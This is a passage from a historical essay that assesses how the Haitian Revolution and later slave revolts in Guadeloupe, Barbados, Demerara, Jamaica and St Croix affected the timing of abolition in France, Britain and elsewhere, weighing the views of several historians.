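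Popkin argues that France had little to lose by the decree, since Britain had already captured Martinique and Guadeloupe, France's two smaller Caribbean colonies. In fact, British troops landed on Martinique the day after the vote and took Guadeloupe in April. But they had been in Saint-Domingue since September 1793, so Popkin is still right that the Convention was giving up property it was likely to lose anyway. He also points out that the decree never took effect in France's Indian Ocean colonies, which the British were not threatening.

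Military need alone can't explain the Convention's vote to abolish slavery, because other governments at war in the Caribbean armed some enslaved men without freeing everyone else. The Convention voted in its most radical months, when respect for property was weakest and many deputies saw the planters as traitors. The three deputies from Saint-Domingue would probably have found much less support two years earlier or later.

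Louverture joined the French in May 1794. Historians disagree about whether he already knew of the vote in Paris. His troops were the best organized in the colony, and the balance of the war soon shifted. Geggus writes in *The British Army and the Slave Revolt* that more than 20,000 British soldiers went to Saint-Domingue in the 1790s. The survivors withdrew in 1798.

The Nation and History Today both say that Britain lost 90,000 soldiers across the Caribbean, while *What really ended slavery?* (Blackburn 2007) says that Britain sent 90,000. The second claim is much more likely. About half of the soldiers Britain sent to the Caribbean in these years died there, most of them from disease.

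Louverture governed Saint-Domingue until 1802, and the freedom he defended was narrower than many of his people wanted. He needed money for his army, and only the plantations could supply it. So he ordered most former slaves back to field work, with pay and more free time but no right to leave or to farm their own land. In 1801 he crushed a rebellion led by Moyse, one of his closest followers, who wanted to divide the land more evenly.

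### Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue in 1802

In Guadeloupe, freedom arrived with a French expedition after the Convention had voted to abolish slavery, whereas the people of Saint-Domingue had largely won it before Paris was consulted. In 1794 a French commissioner, Victor Hugues, landed in Guadeloupe with 1,200 men and the Convention's decree, against a British garrison of about 4,000. He offered freedom to anyone who would fight, and by December he and his black recruits had driven the British out.

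In late 1801 Britain and France made peace, and French ships could cross the Atlantic safely again. Napoleon sent armies to Saint-Domingue and Guadeloupe. In Guadeloupe many black soldiers fought back. Louis Delgrès, an officer of color, blew himself up with several hundred followers in May 1802 rather than surrender. The French won within weeks and restored slavery.

The larger army, under Napoleon's brother-in-law Charles Leclerc, landed in Saint-Domingue early in 1802 and did well at first. It took the ports, and several of Louverture's generals changed sides, including the ablest, Jean-Jacques Dessalines. Louverture stopped fighting in May. The French arrested him in June, and he died in a French prison the next year.

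Small bands in the hills kept fighting after their generals had given up. James rightly stressed this, because they kept the war going until news came that the French had restored slavery in Guadeloupe. After that, hardly anyone in Saint-Domingue could doubt that Leclerc had come to do the same there. Dessalines and most of the black and mixed-race soldiers turned on the French that autumn.

Yellow fever was already killing the French faster than the fighting was, and it killed Leclerc too. War with Britain resumed in May 1803 and cut the French off from supplies and reinforcements. They surrendered at the end of the year, having lost about 50,000 men.

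| Colony | What happened after the decree of 1794 | What happened in 1802 | When slavery finally ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue | Louverture's army defended the freedom proclaimed in 1793 | Napoleon's army landed, and lost the war the following year | 1793 |
| Guadeloupe | A French expedition expelled the British and freed the enslaved people | Napoleon's army restored slavery | 1848 |
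| Martinique | British occupation kept the decree out | Britain returned the island to France with slavery intact | 1848 |
| Réunion, in the Indian Ocean | Colonists never applied the decree | Slavery continued | 1848 |

Judging by the other three colonies, France would have freed the people enslaved in Saint-Domingue in 1848 even without a successful revolt, or perhaps later, since a colony of that size would have given the planters far more influence in Paris. On this estimate, the insurgents brought emancipation forward by about 55 years for several hundred thousand people, but probably well over 100,000 black people died in the wars.

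The comparison with Guadeloupe shows that the decree of 1794 gave little protection by itself, because Napoleon could reverse it wherever he could win the war. It does not show that the people of Saint-Domingue fought harder. Saint-Domingue had more than five times as many people as Guadeloupe and much more mountain country to retreat to, and its people had Guadeloupe's defeat as a warning. The fever and the British navy also helped them.

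### From the British vote of 1792 to the ban of 1807

Abolitionists in Britain were already campaigning against the slave trade when the revolt began, and at first the revolt helped them. They could point out that planters in Saint-Domingue had imported huge numbers of Africans in the years just before. Thomas Clarkson and an anonymous pamphleteer warned in 1792 that Britain would face a revolt like Saint-Domingue's in its own colonies if the trade continued. In April 1792 the House of Commons voted by a large majority to end the trade in 1796, though the House of Lords never agreed. Morgan thinks that the abolitionists' arguments about Saint-Domingue had some influence on the Commons vote.

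Then the campaign stalled. Reports of massacre and ruin reached Britain from Saint-Domingue, and from February 1793 Britain was at war with a French republic whose radicals, the Jacobins, supported emancipation. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, told Clarkson that the Jacobins' support for abolition was damaging the cause. The writer and politician Edmund Burke, who had spoken for abolition in 1792, now preferred to regulate the slave trade. French planters offered to help Britain occupy their islands, and ministers who hoped to gain more sugar colonies had little reason to cut off the supply of enslaved workers.

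Morgan estimates that these events set British abolition back by a decade. Some of that delay was due to the war and the fear of revolution in Europe, which Britain would have faced without any revolt in the Caribbean. Support for abolition was also stronger than it seemed. In 1796 the Commons rejected an abolition bill by only four votes, though the Lords would very likely have blocked it if it had passed.

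Haiti's independence changed the argument again. The abolitionist James Stephen urged Britain in an 1804 pamphlet to ally itself with the former slaves. Another abolitionist, Henry Brougham, argued in a pamphlet the same year that bringing more African captives into such an unstable region was mad, and campaigners sent the pamphlet to every member of Parliament. *The Times* of London, until then hostile to Haiti and to abolition, came out in favor of ending the slave trade.

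Keane-Dawes (2015), in *The Tardy Triumphs of a Cautious Policy*, shows that abolitionist writers had used Saint-Domingue in this way since 1792, and follows the historian Claudius Fergus, who holds that fear of revolt moved British officials to act. The pamphlets are good evidence of what campaigners thought would frighten Parliament, but weaker evidence that it was frightened. From 1795, the British government, short of white soldiers, bought Africans from slave ships and armed them. It raised twelve regiments of enslaved men and became the largest single buyer of newly arrived captives. Ministers would hardly have done this if they had thought Africans too dangerous to import, which counts against Fergus's argument. In 1807 the government freed the ten thousand men then serving.

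The loss of France's sugar colony better explains why Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807. Members of Parliament had worried that if Britain gave up the trade, French merchants would take it over and French planters would undersell British ones. By 1804 France had lost its richest colony, and by 1807 its navy had shrunk to its smallest size of the war, so abolition was much safer for Britain than it had been in 1792.

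Wartime reasoning also contributed a good deal to the final steps. In 1806 Parliament stopped British ships from carrying captives to foreign colonies and conquered islands, arguing that this strengthened Britain's rivals. By Morgan's figures, the measure ended about three-quarters of the British slave trade. Parliament banned the rest in March 1807.

Politics in London had also changed, for reasons that had little to do with Haiti. In 1805 the Commons impeached Henry Dundas, the minister who had done most to delay abolition. Pitt, who had always declined to make abolition a government measure, died in January 1806, and his successor, Lord Grenville, put his own authority behind the bill.

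Denmark and the United States also banned the trade, and Haiti seems to have had little influence on when they did so. The Danish government acted in March 1792, mainly because it expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then put pressure on smaller countries. The US Constitution of 1787 had forbidden Congress to ban the trade before 1808. Congress passed a ban in March 1807 that took effect on the first day allowed, so the revolution cannot have brought the American ban forward, though it may have helped to prevent a delay.

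Whether the Haitian Revolution hastened Britain's ban on the slave trade depends on what would have happened instead. The ban would probably have come later than 1807 if Britain had fought the same war against a France that still owned a productive Saint-Domingue. But if neither France nor Saint-Domingue had had a revolution, the House of Commons majority that voted for gradual abolition in 1792 might have prevailed in the 1790s.

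### The growth of slavery in Cuba and elsewhere

The revolution destroyed the world's largest sugar industry. Sugar prices rose, and planters elsewhere rushed to replace the lost supply. Francisco de Arango, who represented Havana's planters in Madrid, heard about the revolt in November 1791 and immediately wrote to the Spanish crown that Cuba should take advantage of it. The crown extended the island's open slave trade, which it had first allowed in 1789.

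The naturalist Alexander von Humboldt, who visited Cuba in 1800 and 1804, collected the Havana customs returns. Sugar exports rose from about 85,000 boxes in 1791 to about 204,000 in 1802. He estimated that slave traders had brought about 91,000 Africans to the whole island in the centuries before 1790. They landed about 225,000 at Havana alone between 1790 and 1820. Censuses counted about 85,000 enslaved people in Cuba in 1792, 199,000 in 1817 and 436,000 in 1841.

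By 1841, Cuba held about 350,000 more enslaved people than in 1792, an increase equal to nearly three-quarters of the number enslaved in Saint-Domingue before the revolt. The revolution was not the only cause. Spain had already opened the trade, demand for sugar was growing, and Cuba had plenty of unused land. Planters in Saint-Domingue had been buying about 30,000 Africans a year in the late 1780s, and the revolution ended those purchases. Havana's imports averaged a little over 7,000 a year between 1790 and 1820. Planters in Brazil and Jamaica also bought more people, which offset part of the decline, but the revolution may still have reduced the slave trade overall while greatly expanding slavery in Cuba.

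The defeat of Leclerc's army led Napoleon to give up his plans for an American empire and sell Louisiana to the United States in 1803, which opened a vast new territory to slaveholders. South Carolina reopened its slave trade that December, and traders landed roughly 40,000 Africans at Charleston before the federal ban took effect. The reopening angered people in the other states and strengthened the case for the ban. American slavery did not depend on the Atlantic trade, however, because the enslaved population was growing by natural increase.

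Slaveholders also responded with tighter laws. In 1795 North Carolina restricted the entry of people enslaved in the West Indies, for fear that they would bring the revolt with them. In 1806 Virginia required newly freed people to leave the state within a year, which discouraged owners from freeing people. Virginia's lawmakers also had a more immediate reason, since in 1800 the authorities had uncovered a plan by an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel to lead a revolt near Richmond.

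Further north, the same fear may have had the opposite effect. Refugee planters from Saint-Domingue were arriving in New York and Philadelphia with the people they enslaved. The Nation links this to the gradual emancipation laws of New York in 1799 and New Jersey in 1804, which discouraged such arrivals. But Pennsylvania had passed a similar law in 1780 and Connecticut in 1784, so New York and New Jersey were following their neighbors at least as much as reacting to Haiti.

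### Haiti's bargain with Bolívar

Haiti's governments could do little openly against slavery abroad, because the surrounding powers all had larger navies and most refused to recognize the country. The main exception came in 1816, when President Alexandre Pétion helped Simón Bolívar, who was fighting for the independence of Spanish South America and needed a base after losing his war in Venezuela. Pétion gave him arms and supplies, and several hundred Haitian soldiers joined his expedition. In return, Pétion asked Bolívar to free his own slaves and end slavery in the lands he liberated.

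Bolívar kept the first part of his promise but only some of the second. In June 1816 he offered freedom to enslaved men who joined his army, and declared that those who refused would remain slaves, along with their families. Landowners in the new republics then resisted anything faster than gradual abolition. In 1821 the congress of Gran Colombia, the state Bolívar had founded, freed children born to enslaved women from then on, but required them to work for their mothers' owners until they were eighteen. Venezuela did not abolish slavery until 1854.

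Pétion's bargain still mattered because it made emancipation part of the independence movement's program when its leaders were desperate for help. It probably did less for emancipation than the war itself, in which both sides needed soldiers and so had the same reason to free slaves that Sonthonax had in 1793.

### Where the historians conflict

James, Robin Blackburn, David Geggus and Seymour Drescher agree on most of the events in Saint-Domingue and differ mainly over who drove them and what they changed elsewhere. James gave most of the credit to ordinary former slaves and their local leaders, who kept fighting when the famous generals gave in. He argued that Pitt encouraged the campaign against the British slave trade in the 1780s because ending the trade would deprive Saint-Domingue of workers, and stopped once Britain had a chance to seize the colony.

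Blackburn is also struck by Pitt's change of mind and links it to the hope of conquest. History Today's account, which draws on Wilberforce, instead argues that Pitt supported abolition in his speeches but would not risk his government on it because he needed the support of the king and Dundas. This explanation fits the events of 1792 better than James's theory does, because Pitt was already refusing to make abolition a government measure before Britain had any prospect of taking Saint-Domingue.

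Blackburn calls the British ban of 1807 "in large part a consequence" of the Haitian Revolution. Drescher, as Keane-Dawes summarizes his position in a 2001 volume edited by Geggus, grants that the revolution was a powerful symbol but finds no conclusive evidence that it decided the debates over abolition. Their disagreement is a factual one about what changed votes between 1804 and 1807. Blackburn can point to Brougham's pamphlet and to the timing of the campaign's revival. Drescher can reply that a pamphlet on every member's desk proves little about how the members voted, and that sympathy for abolition was widespread in Britain before August 1791.

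Geggus takes a position between them. He treats the revolt as indispensable to emancipation in Saint-Domingue, but is more cautious than Blackburn about its influence on revolts elsewhere. He found that many of the revolts and plots of the 1790s followed rumors that a king or parliament had granted freedom, or occurred where war had drawn soldiers away. If he is right, some of them would have happened without Haiti's example.

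David Brion Davis claimed more narrowly in the same volume that the revolution restrained the spread of plantation slavery in Trinidad and the Guianas. Parliament limited the supply of captives to Trinidad in 1802, and an order in council did the same for the conquered Dutch colonies in Guiana in 1805. Fear of another Saint-Domingue was one argument for these limits. Abolitionists also argued that Britain might have to return the conquests when peace came, and would then have paid to develop an enemy's plantations.

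## Revolts in Barbados, Demerara and Jamaica and the British Act of 1833

When Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, roughly three-quarters of a million people remained enslaved in the British colonies. Thousands of them revolted in Barbados in 1816, in Demerara (now part of Guyana) in 1823, and in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Troops defeated all three revolts. But the Jamaican revolt began only twenty months before the Act abolishing slavery became law, and historians who think a defeated revolt can hasten emancipation usually base their argument on Jamaica.

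### Barbados in 1816

In 1815 William Wilberforce proposed that Parliament make the colonies register every enslaved person, so that planters could not hide smuggled Africans. Planters in Barbados denounced the plan, and their servants heard them. Many enslaved people concluded that the British government wanted to free them and that their owners were refusing. The Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* describes how rangers, drivers, carpenters and house servants, the people owners trusted most, told others that they would have to fight for their freedom.

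Enslaved people in Barbados rose on the evening of Easter Sunday, led by Bussa, the head ranger at Bayley's plantation, and soon held about half the island. The militia and a regiment of black soldiers defeated them within three days. The authorities executed 111 enslaved people and four free people of color, and militiamen shot others dead without trial.

That June a white Barbadian wrote, "I would not give a year's purchase for any island we now have". A year's purchase is one year's income from a property, and land normally sold for many times that. Few planters were alarmed enough to sell.

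The Barbados revolt set back the campaigners in Britain. *Slave Rebellions in the Discourse of British Anti-Slavery* (Matthews, 2002) quotes the historian Michael Craton, who wrote that Wilberforce's circle thought it best to "rest on their oars" after the revolt. Craton held that revolts up to 1823 hurt the cause because nobody in Britain dared to defend the rebels in public and the government withdrew its support from the abolitionists whenever a revolt broke out.

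### Demerara in 1823 and the death of John Smith

In January 1823 campaigners founded the Anti-Slavery Society. The aim stated in its full name was only the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery. In May Thomas Fowell Buxton, a member of Parliament and one of the society's leaders, proposed laws to limit punishments and improve conditions. *Dissenting Missionaries, Public Opinion and the Campaign Against British Colonial Slavery, 1831-1834* (Haigh, 2019) recounts how George Canning, speaking for the government, persuaded the House of Commons to ask the colonies to make the improvements themselves.

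When the government's instructions reached Demerara, the authorities delayed announcing them. Servants overheard talk of a new law, and word spread that the king had granted freedom and the owners were hiding it. Geggus found the same rumor behind many revolts of the 1790s. In August about 10,000 people rose on the plantations along the coast. Most seized guns and locked their overseers in the stocks, and they killed only two or three white people. Soldiers and militia killed about two hundred rebels, and the courts hanged dozens more.

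The colonists blamed John Smith, a missionary whose chapel several of the leaders had attended, and tried him for instigating the revolt. His accusers used his private journal against him. Buxton told Parliament in 1832 that Smith had written in it that the evils of slavery could not be mitigated and that "the system must be abolished" (Hansard, *Slavery in the Colonies*). The court sentenced Smith to hang, and he died in jail in February 1824 before a royal reprieve could reach him. Colonists in Barbados turned on another missionary, the Methodist William Shrewsbury.

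Smith's death gave British churchgoers a martyr, and campaigners began to use revolts in their own arguments. Elizabeth Heyrick, a radical abolitionist from Leicester, described slave risings as self-defense. The *Edinburgh Review*, a journal sympathetic to abolition, told the planters that without British troops they could not hold their property for twenty-four hours. Matthews cites such passages to argue, against Craton, that revolts helped the campaign from the start. She concedes that too few members of Parliament found the warnings convincing.

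The Demerara revolt therefore limits how much of abolition the Jamaican revolt can explain. It had most of the same features, including thousands of rebels, savage reprisals, a persecuted missionary and an organized campaign in Britain. But the Commons rejected a motion to condemn Smith's trial, and Parliament left slavery to the colonial assemblies for another nine years.

### Rumors of freedom in Jamaica

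By 1830 the campaigners were losing patience with the assemblies. At the Anti-Slavery Society's annual meeting that May, Henry Pownall, one of its younger members, proposed immediate freedom for newborn children. The meeting adopted his proposal over the leaders' more cautious wording. The next year, radical members set up the Agency Committee, which paid lecturers to tour Britain calling for immediate emancipation.

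Officials in the Colonial Office, the ministry that supervised the colonies, were reaching similar conclusions, and some had begun to urge emancipation in 1831, before the revolt. They had spent years asking the assemblies for reforms. In 1826 the government sent out eight model bills, and according to Edward Stanley, who became colonial secretary in 1833, no colony passed any of them.

Henry Taylor, who ran the office's West Indian desk, later wrote in *Autobiography of Henry Taylor* that he and his colleagues had helped to stir up the public. By his account, the government had appointed protectors of slaves in the few colonies it ruled directly, and they reported on cruelties every half year. Taylor and a junior clerk drafted careful replies that brought out the worst cases. The office then laid the reports and replies before Parliament, and the abolitionist Zachary Macaulay reprinted them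 in his monthly magazine. Taylor thought that news of the growing outcry led enslaved people in the colonies to believe that the king had freed them.

Jamaican planters spread the rumor further by holding angry public meetings about the British government's intentions. Free people of color had just received legal equality with whites, and many enslaved people thought they would be freed next. On 22 December 1831 the governor, Lord Belmore, issued a proclamation denying that freedom was coming.

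Marques complains that historians who credit revolts with emancipation usually reverse cause and effect. He has a point about Jamaica, where the antislavery campaign began before the revolt, but the revolt could still have affected the campaign.

### Samuel Sharpe's plan

Samuel Sharpe was an enslaved domestic servant in Montego Bay, the main port of western Jamaica. He could read, and his role as a Baptist deacon gave him a reason to travel between estates and hold meetings. *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean Hasten the End of Slavery* (Gott, 2020) attributes the strike chiefly to him and cites the Methodist missionary Henry Bleby, who called Sharpe the most remarkable and intelligent slave he had ever met.

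Sharpe planned a mass refusal to work. After their few days off at Christmas, enslaved people in Jamaica would stay at home until their owners agreed to pay wages. The sugar harvest was about to begin, so idle mills would soon cost the owners a great deal. Leaders on each estate swore an oath to hold out.

Some of them also collected the few guns they could find, in case soldiers tried to force people back to work. Historians know much of the plan from missionaries such as Bleby, who spoke with Sharpe in prison. The missionaries had good reason to stress how peaceful Sharpe's intentions had been, because colonists were accusing them of inciting a massacre. But the course of the revolt, in which the rebels burned hundreds of buildings and killed very few people, supports their account.

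Historians disagree about why the revolt broke out where it did. Some think conditions had been getting worse, and point out that deaths among enslaved Jamaicans exceeded births by a widening margin between 1817 and 1832. Ward finds that this margin came mainly from the ageing of the last people born in Africa, and that the Jamaican-born population was replacing itself by the late 1820s.

Ward also finds that running away did not increase during the decade and was usually less common than the island average on the estates that later rebelled, so unusually frequent flight does not explain the revolt. The rebel parishes, St James and Hanover, had many Baptists. Baptist missionaries gave their deacons more freedom than other missionaries did, and Ward thinks this supplied the organization that a rising needed.

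### From strike to war

On the night of 27 December someone set fire to Kensington, a hilltop estate in St James, and other estates were soon burning across the west. The local militia retreated to the coast. For about a week the rebels held much of the interior, an area of some 750 square miles.

Barnes argues in *Revolutionary Jamaica* that after owners refused to pay wages, the leaders set out to drive the white and colored proprietors off the island and run the plantations themselves. He notes that the rebels attacked the houses but left the growing cane, which they meant to harvest. This may be right, although the fires also destroyed sugar works that the rebels would have needed to process the cane.

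British regulars landed early in January, and their commander offered a pardon to anyone who went back to work, except the leaders. Most people went back. Smaller bands fought on in the hills until the end of the month, hunted by soldiers, militia and maroons, whose treaties still obliged them to help put down rebels. The authorities then executed more than three hundred people by hanging or firing squad. Sharpe was among the last, hanged in Montego Bay on 23 May 1832 after saying he would "rather die on yonder gallows than live in slavery".

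Estimates of the number who took part range from about 20,000 to more than 60,000, out of roughly 300,000 people enslaved on the island. Nobody kept a list, and it's unclear who should count as a participant. Sharpe's plan was for people to stay home when the work bell rang, but some who stayed home may only have been hiding from the militia. The higher figures probably include almost everyone on the estates where work stopped. Even the lowest estimate would mean that about one in fifteen enslaved Jamaicans took part.

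The sources also differ on how many people died. Ward puts the number of enslaved people killed at about 500, close to the official total of some 200 dead in the fighting and just over 300 executed. Understanding Slavery Initiative gives about 900, probably to allow for people the militia shot without recording it. Barnes and Understanding Slavery Initiative say fourteen planters died. Taylor wrote that no white people died, but he was writing from memory more than thirty years later.

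Ward says the rebels damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates, while the Understanding Slavery Initiative counts 226 damaged properties. Both figures can be right, because many of the properties were coffee plantations, cattle farms or smallholdings. Barnes puts the damage at more than £1 million.

### News, chapels and committees

News of the revolt took about seven weeks to cross the Atlantic. The Anti-Slavery Society discussed the revolt on 27 February 1832. On 9 March The London Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed a dispatch Belmore had written on 16 January. He reported detaining a missionary named Box, who he had first thought was a Baptist but now knew was a Methodist.

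| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 1831 | Kensington estate burns, and the revolt spreads across western Jamaica |
| January to March 1832 | Troops end the revolt; colonists arrest missionaries and destroy chapels |
| Late February 1832 | The news reaches London |
| April 1832 | The Anti-Slavery Society calls on Parliament to free everyone at once |
| 24 May 1832 | Buxton asks the Commons for a committee on ending slavery |
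| June 1832 | The Reform Act becomes law |
| Summer 1832 | Parliamentary committees question missionaries, planters and officials |
| December 1832 to January 1833 | Voters elect the first reformed House of Commons |
| 14 May 1833 | Stanley presents the government's plan |
| 28 August 1833 | The Act for the abolition of slavery receives royal assent |

In Jamaica many colonists took revenge on the missionaries. They formed a Church Union to drive the missionaries off the island, and by Buxton's count they destroyed fourteen chapels, sometimes with magistrates looking on. The authorities arrested several missionaries for inciting the revolt and later dropped the charges. Three of them, the Baptist William Knibb and the Methodists Peter Duncan and John Barry, sailed for Britain, where they gave evidence to the parliamentary committees and joined the Agency Committee's speaking campaign. Knibb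 toured the country for two years.

The revolt also gave planters an argument against emancipation. According to Hansard, a speaker for the West Indian interest told the Commons on 23 March that Jamaica had seen no insurrection between 1760 and 1817, and that each one since had followed a debate in Parliament. His history was unreliable, but even if he was right, Parliament would have had to stop discussing slavery to prevent another revolt, which it could hardly do by 1832, with thousands of petitions arriving. An abolitionist could accept that debates caused revolts and conclude that Parliament should settle the matter quickly.

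The Anti-Slavery Society demanded more after news of the Jamaican insurrection arrived. In 1831 Buxton had asked the Commons to free children. On 3 April 1832 James Stephen, who had once urged Britain to ally itself with Haiti, advised the Society to accept nothing short of immediate and general abolition. He wrote that the insurrection had strongly confirmed his views. The Society agreed that month to ask for the freedom of everyone still enslaved, and in its resolutions over the next five months it repeatedly warned of further bloodshed.

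On 24 May, the day after Sharpe's execution, Buxton asked for a select committee to consider how to end slavery at the earliest date compatible with everyone's safety. The Commons agreed to appoint one, but added words tying it to the cautious resolutions of 1823.

### How far fear of another revolt moved the government

Buxton told the Commons in March 1832 that if Parliament did not settle the question soon, "it would settle itself in an alarming way". In May he said that the only alternative to freeing the slaves would be a "servile war", meaning a general slave revolt. He had an interest in frightening other members, but Matthews finds the same fear in Buxton's private papers, where he prayed for the slaves to gain their liberty peacefully and for God to protect their masters from ruin. In June 1833 he told a fellow abolitionist, Joseph Sturge, that if the bill had failed, slavery "would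 have been extinguished by a rebellion".

Private letters like these show that the campaigners' fear was genuine. Fewer such letters survive from the people who made the decision. In April 1833 Macaulay warned Henry Brougham, who was by then lord chancellor and a member of the cabinet, that a long delay would lead to "anarchy and blood". But Taylor says that Brougham had been mainly responsible for the cabinet's rejection of a more complete plan of emancipation weeks earlier, so he may have been hard to frighten.

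Lord Howick, the junior minister at the Colonial Office and the prime minister's son, wanted quick action. In the debate of 23 March 1832, a speaker whom Matthews identifies as Howick said that further delay "might lead to great disasters". The House was debating sugar duties, and he was answering a complaint about how the government treated the colonies, so the disasters may have included a breach with the planters as well as another revolt. He was more definite in a letter to Taylor after the Act had passed, writing that if trouble came, it would be because the grant of freedom was incomplete.

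Taylor feared emancipation itself. He wrote to Howick that a slave who saw Parliament take away his master's right to own people might not see why the master should keep the land. At the end of 1832, a year after the revolt, he was still proposing a gradual scheme. The government would buy each enslaved man his Mondays and Tuesdays, and he would use his earnings on those days to buy Wednesday, then Thursday, and so on. Taylor calculated that an able-bodied man could free himself in three years and sixteen days. He soon gave up the scheme, partly because he thought it would not satisfy the campaigners or the public, but he also mentioned "succeeding events and louder alarms".

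Lord Goderich, the colonial secretary until the spring of 1833, took the question to the prime minister and the cabinet in November and December 1832. That was nine months after the first reports from Jamaica but just before the general election, so the election may have worried him more than the revolt. When the new Parliament opened in February 1833, the king's speech, in which the government sets out its program, did not mention slavery. Ministers promised a measure only after Buxton pressed them.

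The Commons committee of 1832 probably provides the best official evidence that the Jamaican revolt mattered. It had too much material to cover, so it concentrated on two questions, one of which was whether "the dangers of convulsion" were greater if Parliament withheld freedom or granted it. For years, fear of disorder had mostly helped the planters, because cautious members assumed that sudden freedom would bring violence, as they believed it had in Haiti. After the revolt, they could no longer assume that continuing slavery was safe.

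Matthews says that Stanley gave three reasons for the government's plan in May 1833: the danger of a servile war, the immorality of slavery, and the colonists' defiance. According to Hansard, he opened his speech by describing a public determination to end slavery so strong "that no Minister can venture to disregard it". He then spoke at length about the assemblies' refusals and complained that no colony had stopped the flogging of women.

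The terms of the Act also suggest that ministers were less afraid of revolt than the campaigners. It paid the owners £20 million and required most of the freed people to work for them for up to six more years, though Buxton had warned that unpaid work would itself cause an insurrection.

### Reform, petitions, missionaries and the sugar lobby

Gott concludes that the revolts "obliged a reluctant British government" to abolish slavery, and Barnes that the Baptist War essentially forced Parliament to act. Jacobin's *Jamaica’s 1831 Revolt Dealt a Hammer Blow to Colonial Slavery* (2021), a review of Tom Zoellner's book *Island on Fire*, calls the revolt a critical turning point. Craton was more careful, calling it "perverse" to claim that enslaved people achieved their own emancipation by resistance, but agreeing that by the 1830s resistance and emancipation were clearly intertwined.

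King's Collections' *Emancipation* lists the revolt as a cause alongside public opinion, the Reform Act and the election that followed. One way to judge how much the revolt added is to ask which of the other causes would have existed without it.

Electoral reform would have happened without the Jamaican revolt. The government introduced its first reform bill in March 1831, nine months before the revolt, in response to unrest in Britain. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many seats that had only a handful of voters, including some that West Indian proprietors had controlled. It gave more seats to industrial towns, where many voters belonged to antislavery churches. The antislavery Agency Committee published lists of candidates it approved and disapproved of. Hansard records the Jamaican assembly's complaint that British voters were making candidates pledge to vote on the colonies "according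 to popular dictation". About thirty-five members of the reformed House of Commons had money in the sugar colonies or supported those who did, too few to stop an abolition bill.

Taylor thought that reform and the revolt worked together. He called the revolt "indirectly a death-blow to slavery", but added that the reform of Parliament "might have been sufficient of itself". He had watched the policy change from inside the office, and he had no reason to flatter the rebels, whom he regarded with some contempt. A similar revolt in Demerara had failed to move an unreformed Parliament, which also suggests that reform was essential.

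Mass petitioning also began before the revolt. Parliament received about 5,000 petitions against slavery in the 1830–31 session and about 5,000 more in 1833. In July 1833 the Irish leader Daniel O'Connell told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the country demanded abolition with an almost unanimous voice. The revolt can't have created this movement, but it may have helped to keep it going. Campaigns on this scale are hard to repeat, and without the revolt, many people who had already petitioned in vain might not have done so again.

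The anger over the missionaries, by contrast, came directly from the revolt and the colonists' response to it. Buxton saw its value at once, telling the Commons that the treatment of the missionaries would "infallibly enlist the feelings of the whole of the people of England" against the planters. Haigh concludes that the persecution and Knibb's speaking tour did much to bring evangelical Christians into the last stage of the campaign. His evidence comes largely from newspapers and religious magazines, whose readers already sympathized with missions. But these were the people who mattered, because most of the petitions of 1833 came from English and Welsh towns or from Nonconformist congregations, especially Methodist ones.

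The West Indian lobby was weakening before the revolt, hurt by falling sugar prices. Adolphus Dalrymple, a member of Parliament who sympathized with the planters, said in May 1832 that some estates had run at a loss. Buxton replied that planters had been complaining of ruin for seventy years. But the lobby was still strong enough to affect the outcome. An essay in History in Focus argues that slaveholders did much to determine when and how abolition came, and Michael Taylor's *The Interest* (2020) stresses how effectively the lobby had resisted emancipation since 1807.

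Buxton also read out a protest that planters in the directly ruled colonies had sent to Goderich in October 1831, two months before the revolt. They objected to being gradually regulated out of business, and asked Parliament to move immediately to emancipation and to consider what compensation it owed them. At least some owners were therefore already willing to accept emancipation in return for compensation.

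The revolt weakened the lobby further by making Jamaica's planters depend more on London. Some had talked of leaving the empire and joining the United States, but they had just needed British regiments to save them. They also needed money, and in March 1832 the government offered loans to those whose property the rebels had damaged. It reserved more lasting relief for colonies that accepted its orders on the treatment of enslaved people.

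### The likely date without a revolt

Even if Sharpe had never organized his strike, Britain would have held an election under the new rules at the end of 1832, with candidates pledging themselves against slavery and officials already drafting plans. A bill would probably have reached Parliament within a few years, though it might have taken longer because the House of Lords had a large Conservative majority and ministers showed little urgency even after the revolt. A reasonable guess is that the revolt brought the Act forward by one to five years, during which almost 800,000 people would otherwise have remained enslaved.

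The Jamaican revolt may have affected the content of the 1833 Act more than its timing. In 1831 Buxton was still asking only for the freedom of children, and Taylor's gradual scheme was one of several under discussion in 1832. Countries that freed only the newborn, as Gran Colombia had in 1821, left everyone else enslaved for decades unless a later law freed them. The Anti-Slavery Society's radicals were demanding more than this before the revolt, but its leaders did not ask Parliament to free everyone until after news of the revolt had reached them.

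## Revolt and mass flight in the later emancipations, 1848 to 1888

Historians who credit the Jamaican revolt with hastening the British Act have to guess when Parliament would have acted without it. Two revolts in 1848, on St Croix and Martinique, require much less guesswork because Denmark and France had already decided when slavery would end there. The gap between the planned and actual dates gives a first estimate of how much sooner each revolt brought emancipation.

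### St Croix, July 1848

Denmark's three Caribbean islands, St Croix, St Thomas and St John, had about 22,000 enslaved people in 1846. Three-quarters of them lived on St Croix, which had the best land for sugar. After Britain freed the people enslaved on its islands, the Danish government made small improvements, such as country schools for enslaved children. Hüsgen (2012) argues in *General Buddhoe und Peter von Scholten* that these were meant to delay abolition.

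King Christian VIII decreed that children born from then on would be free and that everyone else would be free in twelve years. St. John Historical Society's *St. John’s Week-long 4th of July Festivities Aren’t Just About United States* dates the decree to 28 July 1847. In the text, which Lectio reprints, he appealed to justice, humanity and the planters' own interest. According to Hüsgen, the government also hoped that twelve more years of unpaid work would save it from compensating the owners.

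*The Abolition of Slavery in 1848*, from the National Museum of Denmark, reports that many enslaved people feared they would not live to see their freedom. They had good reason to fear this, because if three in every hundred died each year, more than a quarter would have been dead by 1859.

In the spring of 1848 the enslaved people of St Croix heard that an uprising in Copenhagen had ended the absolute monarchy, that there was unrest on Martinique and Guadeloupe, and that France had abolished slavery. On the morning of 3 July a crowd marched into Frederiksted, a port at the western end of the island, and threatened to burn the town down unless they were freed. The National Museum puts the crowd at several hundred and Hüsgen at several thousand, while nordics.info's *The 1878 Fireburn uprising in the Danish West Indies* gives more than 8,000 for the revolt. The highest figure is about half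 of the island's enslaved population, so it probably includes people who never entered the town.

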